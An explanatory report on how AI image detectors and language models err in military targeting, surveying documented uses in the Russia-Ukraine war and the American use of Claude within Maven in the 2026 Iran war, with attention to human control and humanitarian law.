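# AI Targeting Errors and Human Control in the Russia-Ukraine War

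## Targeting, AI models and the ways they err

Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, drones have become one of the most common ways each army finds and attacks the other. Both sides now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of that work. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes software that marks vehicles in drone video, keeps a drone on its target when the radio link fails and, on the Ukrainian side, extracts intelligence from intercepted Russian messages.

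All AI targeting software makes mistakes. People disagree about how much it influences the choice of whom and what to attack, and about who is in a position to catch its mistakes. The common claim that "AI makes targeting decisions" covers very different systems, from a program that draws a box around a truck on an officer's screen to a weapon that selects and hits the truck with nobody watching. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an attack proceeds, what kinds of model exist and how each goes wrong.

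### From sighting to strike

Armies describe an attack as a targeting cycle, but they divide the cycle differently. NATO's doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, has six phases that run from the commander's objectives to an assessment of results. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses four. For targets that appear during fighting, the American manual *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out a quicker sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The American sequence is a convenient way to show where software can enter, although neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to NATO and a drone crew under fire may combine several steps.

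A reconnaissance drone might film a boxy green vehicle parked under trees beside a road some kilometres behind the front. At the find step, a person spots the vehicle, or an image detector, a model trained to mark objects in pictures, draws a box around it on the video. The vehicle is so far only an "emerging target", something worth a closer look. The crew then has to fix it, which means establishing exactly where and what it is. American doctrine calls for positive identification at this point. The crew can draw on the detector's label, say "military truck", and on command software such as Ukraine's DELTA, which combines maps, video feeds and target data.

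When the truck drives off, tracking software can keep the box on it from frame to frame. If the track breaks, the crew has to fix the vehicle's position again and may have to find it again first. The main decision comes at the target step, when staff check that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the damage to anything nearby, and choose a weapon. Software can rank the truck against other candidates or propose which unit should strike it, and a language model could summarise the reports about it. Somebody then gives the order and a strike drone flies out, perhaps with onboard software that steers it for the last few hundred metres. Afterwards the crew looks again to judge whether a second strike is necessary, and may use a program to compare pictures from before and after the strike.

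An early error affects the later steps even when those steps work correctly. If the detector labels a bakery van a military truck, the ranking software will rank it as a military truck, the tracker will follow it, and an accurate strike will destroy it. People can stop this at several points if they look at evidence other than the label.

### How an image detector works

To build a detector, engineers collect pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled its class. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes and classes come close to the human ones. For each object it detects in a new frame, the detector then outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Feedback-Enhanced Hallucination-Resistant Vision-Language Model for Real-Time Scene Understanding* (2025) defines this output formally. In *Federated Learning for Object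 Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for drones, a detection counts as correct only if the class is right and the area its box shares with the human-drawn box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives 0.5 as an example. At that setting, a truck with a score of 0.6 appears on the operator's screen, but a camouflaged gun with a score of 0.4 does not. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the gun appear, along with some tractors and sheds. Raising it to 0.7 removes the tractors and sheds, but also the truck.

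Two measures describe this trade-off: recall, the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports precision of 0.988 and recall of 0.965 for a detector of British mammals at a threshold of 0.62. It advises raising the threshold to between 0.75 and 0.85 where users cannot tolerate false positives (flagged objects that are not targets).

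Few detectors do this well on unfamiliar images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) used aerial images to test models that search for any object a user names, and none scored above 28 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. Grounding DINO, which flags objects sparingly, drew one large box around two neighbouring basketball courts. OWLv2 flags more objects and correctly separated the courts, but it also raised many false alarms.

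A high confidence score does not guarantee a high success rate. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a US Air Force test in which an experimental target recogniser performed well under perfect conditions and badly after a subtle change. The system's estimate of its success rate stayed near 90 per cent when the true rate was about 25 per cent. An operator who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of success may be badly wrong, with nothing on the screen to indicate the error.

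### When real targets are rare

Precision is the chance that a flagged object is a real target. It depends on the place as well as the model, because it depends on the base rate, which is the share of all objects in view that are real targets. If π is the base rate, s is recall and q is the share of harmless objects that the model flags, then precision is sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)). *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies this formula to the surveillance of people.

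Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a stretch of front where 500 vehicles in 1,000 are military, it flags 450 of those and 25 civilian ones, so about 95 flags in 100 are right. On a road through a town where 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same software, with the same recall, flags nine of those and about 50 civilian ones, so only about 15 flags in 100 are right.

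American Patriot air-defence batteries had this problem in Iraq in 2003, with radar tracks instead of pictures. Their crews expected heavy missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights. A Pentagon panel put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. One battery shot down a British Tornado that its computer had classified as an incoming missile, killing both crew members. The ratio was only part of the cause. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and the system that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed.

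### Language models, and what "hallucination" means

Developers train a large language model on a vast body of text, from which it learns which words plausibly follow which. It then produces answers, summaries or plans word by word, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. Its characteristic error is hallucination, in which its output presents a claim as fact when the claim is false or unsupported by the input.

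In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Part of their explanation is that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that its training text barely mentions. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model fresh from its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The other part is that most tests developers use to grade models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well will guess.

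An image detector that labels a van "military truck" has misclassified it, which is a different error from a language model making a false statement. The two errors are mathematically related. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when judging whether a given output is valid. In practice, though, the two errors need different checks. An operator can compare a detector's labelled box with the image, and a tester can count its mistakes on labelled frames. A false sentence in a fluent summary can be about anything, and the reader has to go back to the original reports to find it.

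Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text. They can describe a weapon on a truck that carries none. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested these models on pictures in which an essential part of an object had been removed, and they often reported the part as visible. Ordinary detectors also failed, and one labelled a nearby hole as the missing drain hole. But the paper treats the detectors' errors as a limit of performance, which is more likely to improve than the "deeply embedded hallucination" of the vision-language models.

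Public debate does not distinguish these kinds of error, and researchers use the word "hallucination" inconsistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers on hallucination from five major venues and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a category of "classification hallucination", which covers getting an object's colour wrong. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration observe that people often say a device hallucinates whenever its deep-learning software errs. They would reserve the word for errors plausible enough to fool the user. That definition makes sense in a clinic, but it would include some detector errors,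 so using it in an account of targeting would obscure which kind of model made the mistake.

The type of error matters when people assign blame. In March 2026, what appears to have been an American strike hit an elementary school in Iran and killed at least 175 people, mostly schoolgirls. Some people speculated that the cause was Claude Gov, a language model from Anthropic, which had just had a public dispute with the Pentagon. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, thought insufficient or inappropriate data was a more likely cause. Bad data is a separate problem from hallucination and misclassification, because even a perfect model would pass on the errors in its data.

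### Where the person stands

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one an operator has chosen. A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans, but a person makes the choice. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

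A person is usually said to be in the loop if each attack needs their approval, on the loop if they can only interrupt it, and out of the loop if nobody has a role after launch. Decision support has a human in the loop by definition, as Wolf points out in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*. Terminal guidance is harder to classify. The operator is in the loop when choosing the target, but if the link then fails, nobody can call the drone back. If the tracker then shifts from a tank to a tractor, the drone will follow the tractor.

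Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a false positive in an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something intervenes, whereas in a decision-support system it does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Changing a setting can move a system from one category to the other. In the Patriot's manual mode, the operator engages the target the system has picked out; in its automatic mode, the system engages by itself. The hardware is the same in both modes, so inspecting the launcher would not show which mode it had been in on a given day.

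Operators can also approve a machine's recommendation without checking it. In Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The operator had approved the recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a later analysis quoted by Brookings. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice against better evidence. It is one reason many diplomats and lawyers ask for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard under which people must understand and direct an attack and be able to stop it, as well as start it.

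### The legal duties

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Frequently asked questions* states that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting, and that humans remain legally responsible for the use of force. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. NATO's *AJP-3.9* takes "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, with the information reasonably available.

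Rules of engagement also require positive identification, which a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog describes as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. A detector's score alone cannot provide that certainty, because the score may be too high and real targets may be rare among the objects scanned. Even when the label "military truck" is correct, it does not indicate how many people live in the house beside the truck.

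### Why both armies want autonomy

A small attack drone normally depends on a radio link that carries video to the operator and steering commands back. Jamming disrupts that link, often just as the drone nears its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) traces Ukraine's interest in machine vision to this problem. The operator picks the target, the drone stores its image, and software steers the drone the rest of the way even if the link is lost. Russia has built drones on the same principle. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These figures may be too high, though even a much smaller gain would be useful. The study relies on interviews with officers and manufacturers,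 some of whom sell the product, and it acknowledges that a hit may mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

Soldiers are also scarce, especially in Ukraine, whose army faces a much larger one. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim was to take people out of direct combat. Automation also helps the army do more with the soldiers it has, because it shortens training. Learning to use a drone with autonomous features can take between half an hour and a day, whereas training once took many hours of flying. Russia has more soldiers, but its drones also depend on operators and links.

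Fibre-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it, is an alternative to autonomy because jammers cannot affect it. Both armies turned to it in 2024 and early 2025 while machine vision lagged, and in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither was yet using AI drones at scale. With a cable, the operator controls the drone until impact and can still call off the strike, but loses that option when software flies the drone without a link.

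### What outsiders can learn

Nobody outside the two armies has a full record of which model flagged which target and who approved each strike. Officials and manufacturers give the most detail, but both have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do or to keep quiet about failures. Wreckage is harder to fake, and it can show that a drone carried a camera and a processor able to run a detector. But Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones to stop the enemy from copying it, which also keeps investigators from learning what the software did. The unit that carried out a strike usually chooses which video of it to publish. That video may show a drone turning towards a vehicle without showing whether a person or a program turned it, and reports of single incidents often leave this out too.

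Laboratory measurements are easier to check than battlefield claims, but they are made in conditions far from those of combat. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that models tend to fail in settings that differ from their training, and say they lack exact information about how the military products they survey work. A public model's error rate on public images is therefore weak evidence of how well or badly a secret model performs over Donetsk. Written rules, supply contracts and diplomatic statements record what people are permitted to do or have promised to do. Governments and companies keep many of the important details secret, and a delegate who defends human control in Geneva may know little about what drone crews do.

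## Language models in headquarters: what is on the public record

Nobody has publicly documented a large language model choosing a target in the Russia-Ukraine war, or proposing one to an officer. Language software has reached Ukrainian headquarters in other roles. One tool answers soldiers' questions about how to use a program. Another, which offers options to commanders, had run only on test data when the army showed it to journalists in July 2026. Russian developers are also adapting language models for military use, but it is unclear for which tasks. The closest case to a language model proposing targets comes from a different war, the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

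There is little on the public record about language models in headquarters. In 2023 JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre that follows military uses of technology, could not point to any publicly known military use of them in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Modern Warfare*. Much of what has appeared since then is hard to interpret, because officials and journalists say "AI" without saying which kind. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reported for Reuters that Ukraine uses AI to fly drones at targets, to help plan operations and to analyse data on Russian missile attacks. Flying a drone at a target takes image recognition, and ordinary statistics may be enough for the missile data. The planning help could involve a language model, but the report doesn't say whether it does. Broader statements are even less useful. *Artificial intelligence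 in headquarters* (2025), an interview in the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform, presents AI as a "full-fledged participant" in planning, but it is describing modern armies in general.

### The assistant in DELTA

All DELTA users can now ask an AI assistant questions inside the program, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*. A soldier who asks how to build a route on the map gets instructions with pictures instead of having to search the manual or wait for the support team. The assistant handles about a quarter of the questions sent through DELTA's web widget. Requests to the support team through that channel have fallen by roughly 27 per cent, and replies arrive 30 times faster. During trials with military units, the assistant referred some problems to the responsible staff.

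The ministry does not name the model, but it says the assistant draws only on designated sources about the system. This suggests a common design in which software looks up the relevant passages and a language model words the answer. That reduces the risk of hallucination but does not eliminate it, so a soldier could still receive a wrong instruction and plot a route badly. By the ministry's description, the assistant does not read intelligence or assess the enemy, so it is not part of the targeting cycle. It is easy to confuse with DELTA's image recognition, which does look for Russian equipment, because the same announcement mentions both and "AI in DELTA" can mean either.

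### Marichka

A Ukrainian project called Marichka comes much closer to command decisions. The Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented it in Kyiv on 22 July 2026. Yuriy Kliat, who heads the institute, said that headquarters from brigade level upwards take 6 to 12 hours to decide on a combat action, and that Marichka could reduce this to minutes. The developers built it as a closed military system "along the lines of ChatGPT", according to hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026).

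Those hours go largely on paperwork. A commander has to work through about 20 documents before deciding, as dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine are developing an AI system called "Marichka"* explains. The Ukrainian technology site also lists what the system should do:

- collect, process and verify data;
- calculate the balance of forces;
- estimate the resources an action would need and the losses it would cost;
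- simulate the situation on an interactive map;
- alert the headquarters when something changes.

Little on that list requires a language model. Comparing two forces is arithmetic once somebody has the numbers, and armies ran simulations on maps before language models existed. A language model would be most useful for extracting the numbers from the 20 documents and writing up the results. The institute has not disclosed how it divides the work, which affects what can go wrong. If one document reports that a Russian battalion has received forty new vehicles, and the model omits them or attributes them to the neighbouring battalion, the balance of forces will be wrong even if the calculation that follows is flawless. A reckless attack could then look reasonable to the officers planning it.

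Officers at the presentation stressed that the commander keeps the final decision, but Marichka is still a pilot and is not yet involved in command decisions. Its developers built the prototype from open-source information and are testing it on training data, on a small installation run by a Ukrainian provider. It does not yet handle even documents marked for official use. The institute plans to secure the communication channels, then load those documents and secret ones, and later move to higher levels of classification. TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* predicts that accreditation for classified data will be a harder test than the neural network itself. Ukraine ordered an earlier command system for headquarters, Dzvin, in 2016 but froze it in 2021 after disputes over cost, deadlines and who owned the product. It is also not known whether Marichka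 will connect to DELTA, which holds most of the live information about the enemy.

If Marichka enters service as described, it will advise on what a brigade should do, before anyone picks out a particular truck or building. Its advice would still affect targeting, because a plan to attack along one road rather than another also determines where the artillery will fire. Компьютерное Обозрение's *ЗСУ розробляють закриту систему «Марічка» для прискорення ухвалення бойових рішень* (2026), an article in a Ukrainian computing magazine, says the system is expected to speed up the control of both fire and troops. It adds that the developers still have to check the algorithms for errors and distortions in the scenarios they model, since the commander will answer for the result.

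That responsibility is harder to fulfil in a few minutes. A commander who has read only the options, without the knowledge that comes from reading the 20 documents, would have to go back to them to find out that an option rests on a false figure, losing much of the time Marichka was supposed to save.

### Agents, so far mostly in the future tense

Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, told the Drone Autonomy 2026 conference in Lviv that integrating AI agents with command systems was urgent and that work had begun. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. Lebedenko wanted the agents to analyse battlefield conditions in real time and make recommendations to commanders.

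Reports of the speech differ on how far the work has progressed. TechRadar took Lebedenko to mean that the armed forces had started to put agents into their command systems. Ukrinform, Ukraine's national news agency, is more cautious in its fuller account, *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026). There, Lebedenko refers to "projects underway" and describes how command posts from battalion to corps assess the enemy's numbers, training, supplies and weapons. "Right now, people are doing all of this," he says, before asking the audience to imagine AI doing it in seconds.

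Hunder reports that Ukraine's command systems already contain AI tools, but that Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, wants a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level from the frontline unit to strategic command. Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years if the fighting continues. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's article *AI-driven army*, he says AI is now used to analyse large volumes of data, especially for operational planning, and that computer vision is used for the strikes themselves. The article describes AI at every stage from finding a target to assessing the damage, but names no language model. In another ministry article, *Defense AI Center A1*, Tsvok says that people must keep control of final decisions.

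The Boryviter Center of Excellence is testing a neural network called ODCR Assistant, which sifts Russian publications for material of interest to intelligence analysts, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian developers are testing AI that reads Russian sources and filters data*. This smaller project might contribute at the start of the targeting cycle. A post that mentions a fuel depot could in principle lead an analyst to look for it, but the analyst would still have to locate and verify the depot by other means. No one has reported that this has happened.

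### PRISMA and Palantir's catalogue

Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, has worked with Ukraine since 2022. Its software has a better-documented role in strikes than any of the Ukrainian tools above, but that role does not by itself show that a language model is involved.

On 31 May 2026 CNN broadcast a report from a unit of HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, that plans long-range drone attacks inside Russia. It showed a commander with the callsign "Vector" working with Palantir's PRISMA software, which displayed maps, flight paths and data processed by AI. Khomenko's *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* summarises the broadcast in full. PRISMA takes in data from earlier missions on where the Russians intercepted drones, what their radars covered, where their air defences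 were active and which routes the drones flew. It then identifies likely gaps and calculates alternative routes, and operators can change flight plans during a mission.

Other outlets retold the same broadcast, some more dramatically. The Ukrainian news site prm.ua described only what was on the screens. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026) says the AI itself controls thousands of drones at once, and a caption credits PRISMA with processing more than a thousand enemy targets. *General AI*, from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, says PRISMA can process thousands of routes. The difference matters because software that processes targets might be helping to choose among them, while software that processes routes is working out how to reach places people have already chosen. Khomenko's more detailed summary supports the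 second reading. These articles don't corroborate one another, since they all rely on one visit by one television crew.

None of them shows a language model inside PRISMA. The idea that there is one depends on another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects large language models to a customer's data. An operator types a question, and AIP proposes several courses of action and forecasts the outcome of each. The Insider describes AIP soon after PRISMA in an article about Ukraine's army, and adds that armed forces use language models to summarize incoming intelligence. But it does not say that HUR has AIP. A reader can easily conclude from the two descriptions that Vector was consulting a chatbot.

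The evidence linking PRISMA to Gotham, Palantir's main platform for armies and intelligence services, is no stronger. Arkhangel Spetsnaza, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel, suggested that PRISMA is a layer on top of Gotham, but it has no obvious way of knowing this. Palantir's own demonstration video for Gotham briefly shows a battlefield in Ukraine with what may be a target detected by AI, but The Insider could not tell whether the footage showed real use or was an illustration. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister at the time, confirmed that Palantir's systems help to plan strikes deep inside Russia, but he did not name Gotham.

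PRISMA's reported job also gives little reason to assume it uses a language model. Planners have long used ordinary algorithms to find paths through map data such as routes, radar coverage and interception points. A language model might let an operator ask for a route in plain words, but an ordinary algorithm would still calculate it. A routing error can kill people under the flight path by sending drones into air defences or bringing them down short of the target, but it does not select a civilian building as the target.

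A language model would be better suited to another part of Palantir's work. According to dev.ua's *PayPal billionaire, secret service money and AI training grounds*, Fedorov said that Ukraine and the company had introduced AI to process large amounts of intelligence. Intelligence contains a lot of text, which language models are good at condensing, but an analyst who relied on a false summary could nominate the wrong place for attack. Fedorov did not specify the kind of AI, and older software can also sort and search reports. Still, of everything on the Ukrainian public record, this is where a language model could most plausibly be influencing the choice of targets without the public knowing.

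### Russian headquarters

There is less public evidence about Russia. The most specific comes from CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. It finds that Russian developers take language models that anyone can download or buy, adapt them for military use and run them on closed systems on their own premises. These models include Mistral from France, Qwen from China and LLaMA from the United States. Using them lets Russia avoid sanctions and the expense of training a large model from scratch. Running them on closed systems also keeps military data away from foreign companies and prevents those companies from seeing what the models are doing.

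The same list includes YOLO, a family of image detectors, so "military use" covers very different jobs. Translating, summarising reports, writing code and answering questions about equipment would all count, and the sentence is not evidence that Qwen is ranking Ukrainian targets. NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre for command and control, warns of the advantages that digitalisation and AI give Russian forces, but it cites the CSIS study, so its warning is not fully independent evidence.

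Other surveys place Russian language models mainly outside headquarters. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, judged that Russia's main use of AI on the battlefield was to process data, and it mentioned large language models in connection with disinformation abroad. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian history covering 2022 to 2026, similarly describes text generators as tools for fake news sites and false social media accounts, and machine vision as the AI that finds targets.

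A senior Ukrainian air-defence commander told Reuters in April 2026 that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly shorten the preparation for each one (Hunder). This is a Ukrainian estimate of what happens inside Russian headquarters, and it doesn't specify the type of AI. Planning a mass attack involves routes and timing, much like the work PRISMA does for Ukraine, so the commander's concern could be justified even if no language model is involved.

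Some Russian officials use language models outside any military programme. In December 2025 the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned a council that advises Vladimir Putin that officials were relying on Western models for their daily tasks and would inevitably leak state secrets, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Ashmanov was speaking of officials in general rather than staff officers, and he has made his career in the Russian technology industry. Still, his warning suggests a kind of use that would not appear in procurement records.

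### Claude in the Iran war

The American case is much better documented. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, the US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence for commanders. Anthropic's Claude was embedded in the platform, even though the government had announced a ban on the company hours before the bombing began. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reporting by *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, and describes Claude's role as the first large-scale use of generative AI for choosing targets and planning strikes.

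The *Post* reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. *The Guardian* reported that it also recommended weapons, taking into account stock levels and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. dev.ua, citing official figures, writes that Maven helped plan more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

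It is uncertain how much of this Claude did. The newspapers attribute the suggestions to "the system", and Maven includes a good deal besides a language model. According to dev.ua, Maven highlights suspicious objects in the incoming data, groups them into lists of targets and proposes what to strike first, after which a person gives approval. Image detectors could do the highlighting, and coordinates could come from the sensors or from existing databases. Claude may have ranked the candidates, or only summarised the intelligence on each. The published accounts support the claim that a language model was part of a system that proposed targets, but not that Claude picked a thousand targets in a day.

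It is also unclear how closely people checked the proposals. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the *Post* that AI lets the military prepare targets "at machine speed rather than human speed", and that people need to check its output because it makes mistakes. David Leslie, a professor at Queen Mary University of London who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which people who must decide on a strike may feel detached from its consequences because a machine has done the thinking. He did not claim to know how American officers had behaved.

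The missile strike on the Iranian school has drawn the most attention. The Decoder reported that the early death toll of 165 came from Iranian state media and that nobody had independently verified it. It also reported that the school appeared to be close to a military barracks and that the US military was looking into the reports. The Decoder did not link the strike to anything Claude had produced, and the suggestion that Claude was to blame remains speculation.

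The Iran case removes one reason to doubt that Ukraine uses language models in targeting, which is that they are too unreliable for any army to use that way. The US military has done so, in software from a company that also supplies Kyiv. This does not show that Kyiv has the same arrangement. Maven and PRISMA have different users and different reported functions, and a supplier can include a language model in one product and leave it out of another.

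### What silence is worth

The more likely a case would be to come to light, the more the lack of a documented one should count. Suppose someone initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a headquarters in this war uses a language model to propose targets. If they think the public would have had a 40 per cent chance of hearing about such use by now, the lack of a documented case should lower their estimate to about 38 per cent. If they put the chance of hearing about it at 90 per cent, their estimate should fall to about 9 per cent.

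A large official Ukrainian programme would be fairly likely to come to public notice. The defence ministry publicises even a help-desk assistant, the army showed journalists a prototype that had never been used on classified documents, and military intelligence let a television crew film its planning software. Ukraine also wants foreign investment and partners, which gives it a reason to advertise. Lebedenko said in 2026 that people were still doing the assessments he wanted AI agents to do, and Kliat said in July that headquarters still needed hours for each decision. Both were arguing for new systems and may have exaggerated how slow the existing methods were, but neither statement fits well with most brigades already using a language model.

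A secret programme is much less likely to appear on the public record, and Russia has released less about its headquarters than Ukraine has. Americans learned from newspapers how Claude was being used in Maven. Their country was at peace at home, and many officials and contractors were willing to talk. Russian reporters who looked into the same subject would risk prison.

Informal use is the hardest to detect. An intelligence officer on either side could paste a day's reports into a commercial chatbot and ask which depot matters most. The officer might then put that depot at the top of a target list that a commander later approves. There would be no contract or press release, and the strike order would name the people involved but not the chatbot.

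## Image recognition in drones and command systems: makers' accounts, wreckage and footage

Image recognition is much easier to document than an intelligence officer's use of a chatbot on a laptop, because drones crash with their cameras and processors on board, units publish video of their strikes, and manufacturers promote their products to attract customers. This evidence shows that both armies use image detectors in command posts and on drones, and that in most of these systems a person still chooses the target. The dispute is about a few drones that may select targets without a person, especially when they are out of radio contact.

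### Vezha and Avengers

DELTA includes a module called Vezha ("tower"), which gathers live video from Ukrainian drones so that many people can watch and analyse it. Software called Avengers searches that video for targets. Staff can then put a target on DELTA's shared map and pass it to a strike unit, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The Insider reports that another module, Target Hub, distributes targets among neighbouring units.

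Avengers is a decision-support system. If a reconnaissance drone loses its link, Vezha stops receiving pictures and Avengers has nothing to search. Headquarters loses information, but the failure does not set off an attack because Avengers does not steer the drone.

Training material is the best public clue to what such software marks. Avengers Labs, a defence ministry platform on which Ukrainian companies train their own models, holds about 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA. According to The Insider, the labels cover tanks, artillery, air defences, drones and individual infantry soldiers. An enemy tank is normally a lawful target whatever its crew is doing, but a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is not, and the label "infantry" does not distinguish such a soldier from one who can lawfully be attacked.

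The software should save time mainly by sparing people from watching video that shows nothing. CSIS reports that AI replaces 99 per cent of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text, but that figure doesn't apply to video, where somebody still has to check what the software has boxed. That check is easier for the person watching the video than for a crew in another unit, which has to trust that somebody looked if it receives only a symbol on a map. It is unclear from public descriptions of Target Hub how much of the original video is sent with each target.

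### Modules that hold a target

Much of the AI on attack drones does a narrower job. Companies sell it as a module that fits several kinds of drone and consists of a small chip with the software installed and sometimes a camera. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers prefer small models trained on small sets of images, because these run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain when the enemy changes its methods. But a small training set includes fewer of the harmless objects that the model might mistake for a target.

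The TFL-1, from the Ukrainian start-up The Fourth Law, is one such module. *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?*, an explainer from the charity Dignitas Ukraine, describes the company's modules as tracking a target and guiding the drone to it. This is terminal guidance, so the operator picks the target and nobody confirms it a second time. The drone continues if its link to the operator fails after the software has locked on, but if the link fails earlier, the tracker has no object to follow.

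A tracker finds the same patch of image in each new frame without recognising the object, so its typical error is to drift onto something else. The Fourth Law's system apparently recognises objects as well. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, reports that it can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. This seems to be the company's own account, and distinguishing a good decoy from a tank is hard for a small model. The site also quotes a man named Denys, who says drones that take off and "do the job on their own" are still in the future.

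Sources disagree about how far away the software can recognise a target. CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres in earlier versions. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, called the technology still "raw". The manufacturer said that the cameras on small first-person-view (FPV) drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the software had trouble following moving ones, though it worked better on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. CSIS interviewed manufacturers too, so the gap probably reflects different drones and cameras as well as salesmanship. The manufacturer who reported poor results had less to gain from doing so, which makes that account more credible for small drones at that time.

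By October 2026 at least some soldiers were enthusiastic. One told Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) that an operator might not even see a target that the AI had already boxed from a kilometre away. That is an advantage, but it weakens the operator's role as a check, because a person who cannot make out the object can only confirm the box. To judge whether the box contains a military truck, the operator must wait until the drone is closer, and by then jamming may have cut the video.

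The Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, known as Spiderweb, relied on a similar fallback. Dignitas Ukraine writes that the drones used pre-trained shape recognition to lock onto individual bombers, and that onboard software guided them to particular points on the aircraft when the signal dropped. The headline of Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* describes drones that "find and strike" their targets after losing signal, a slightly stronger claim. Finding a bomber is much easier at an airfield that planners have already chosen than on an open road. Few civilian objects on a military runway resemble a strategic bomber, so the base rate of real targets is high and a false positive is less likely to hurt a civilian.

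### The Hornet

The Hornet is a fixed-wing attack drone whose software searches for targets as well as following them. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, the American company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukrainian units have flown it since spring 2025 and now use it heavily against Russian supply trucks. The manufacturer discloses so little that published price estimates range from under €5,000 to $11,000.

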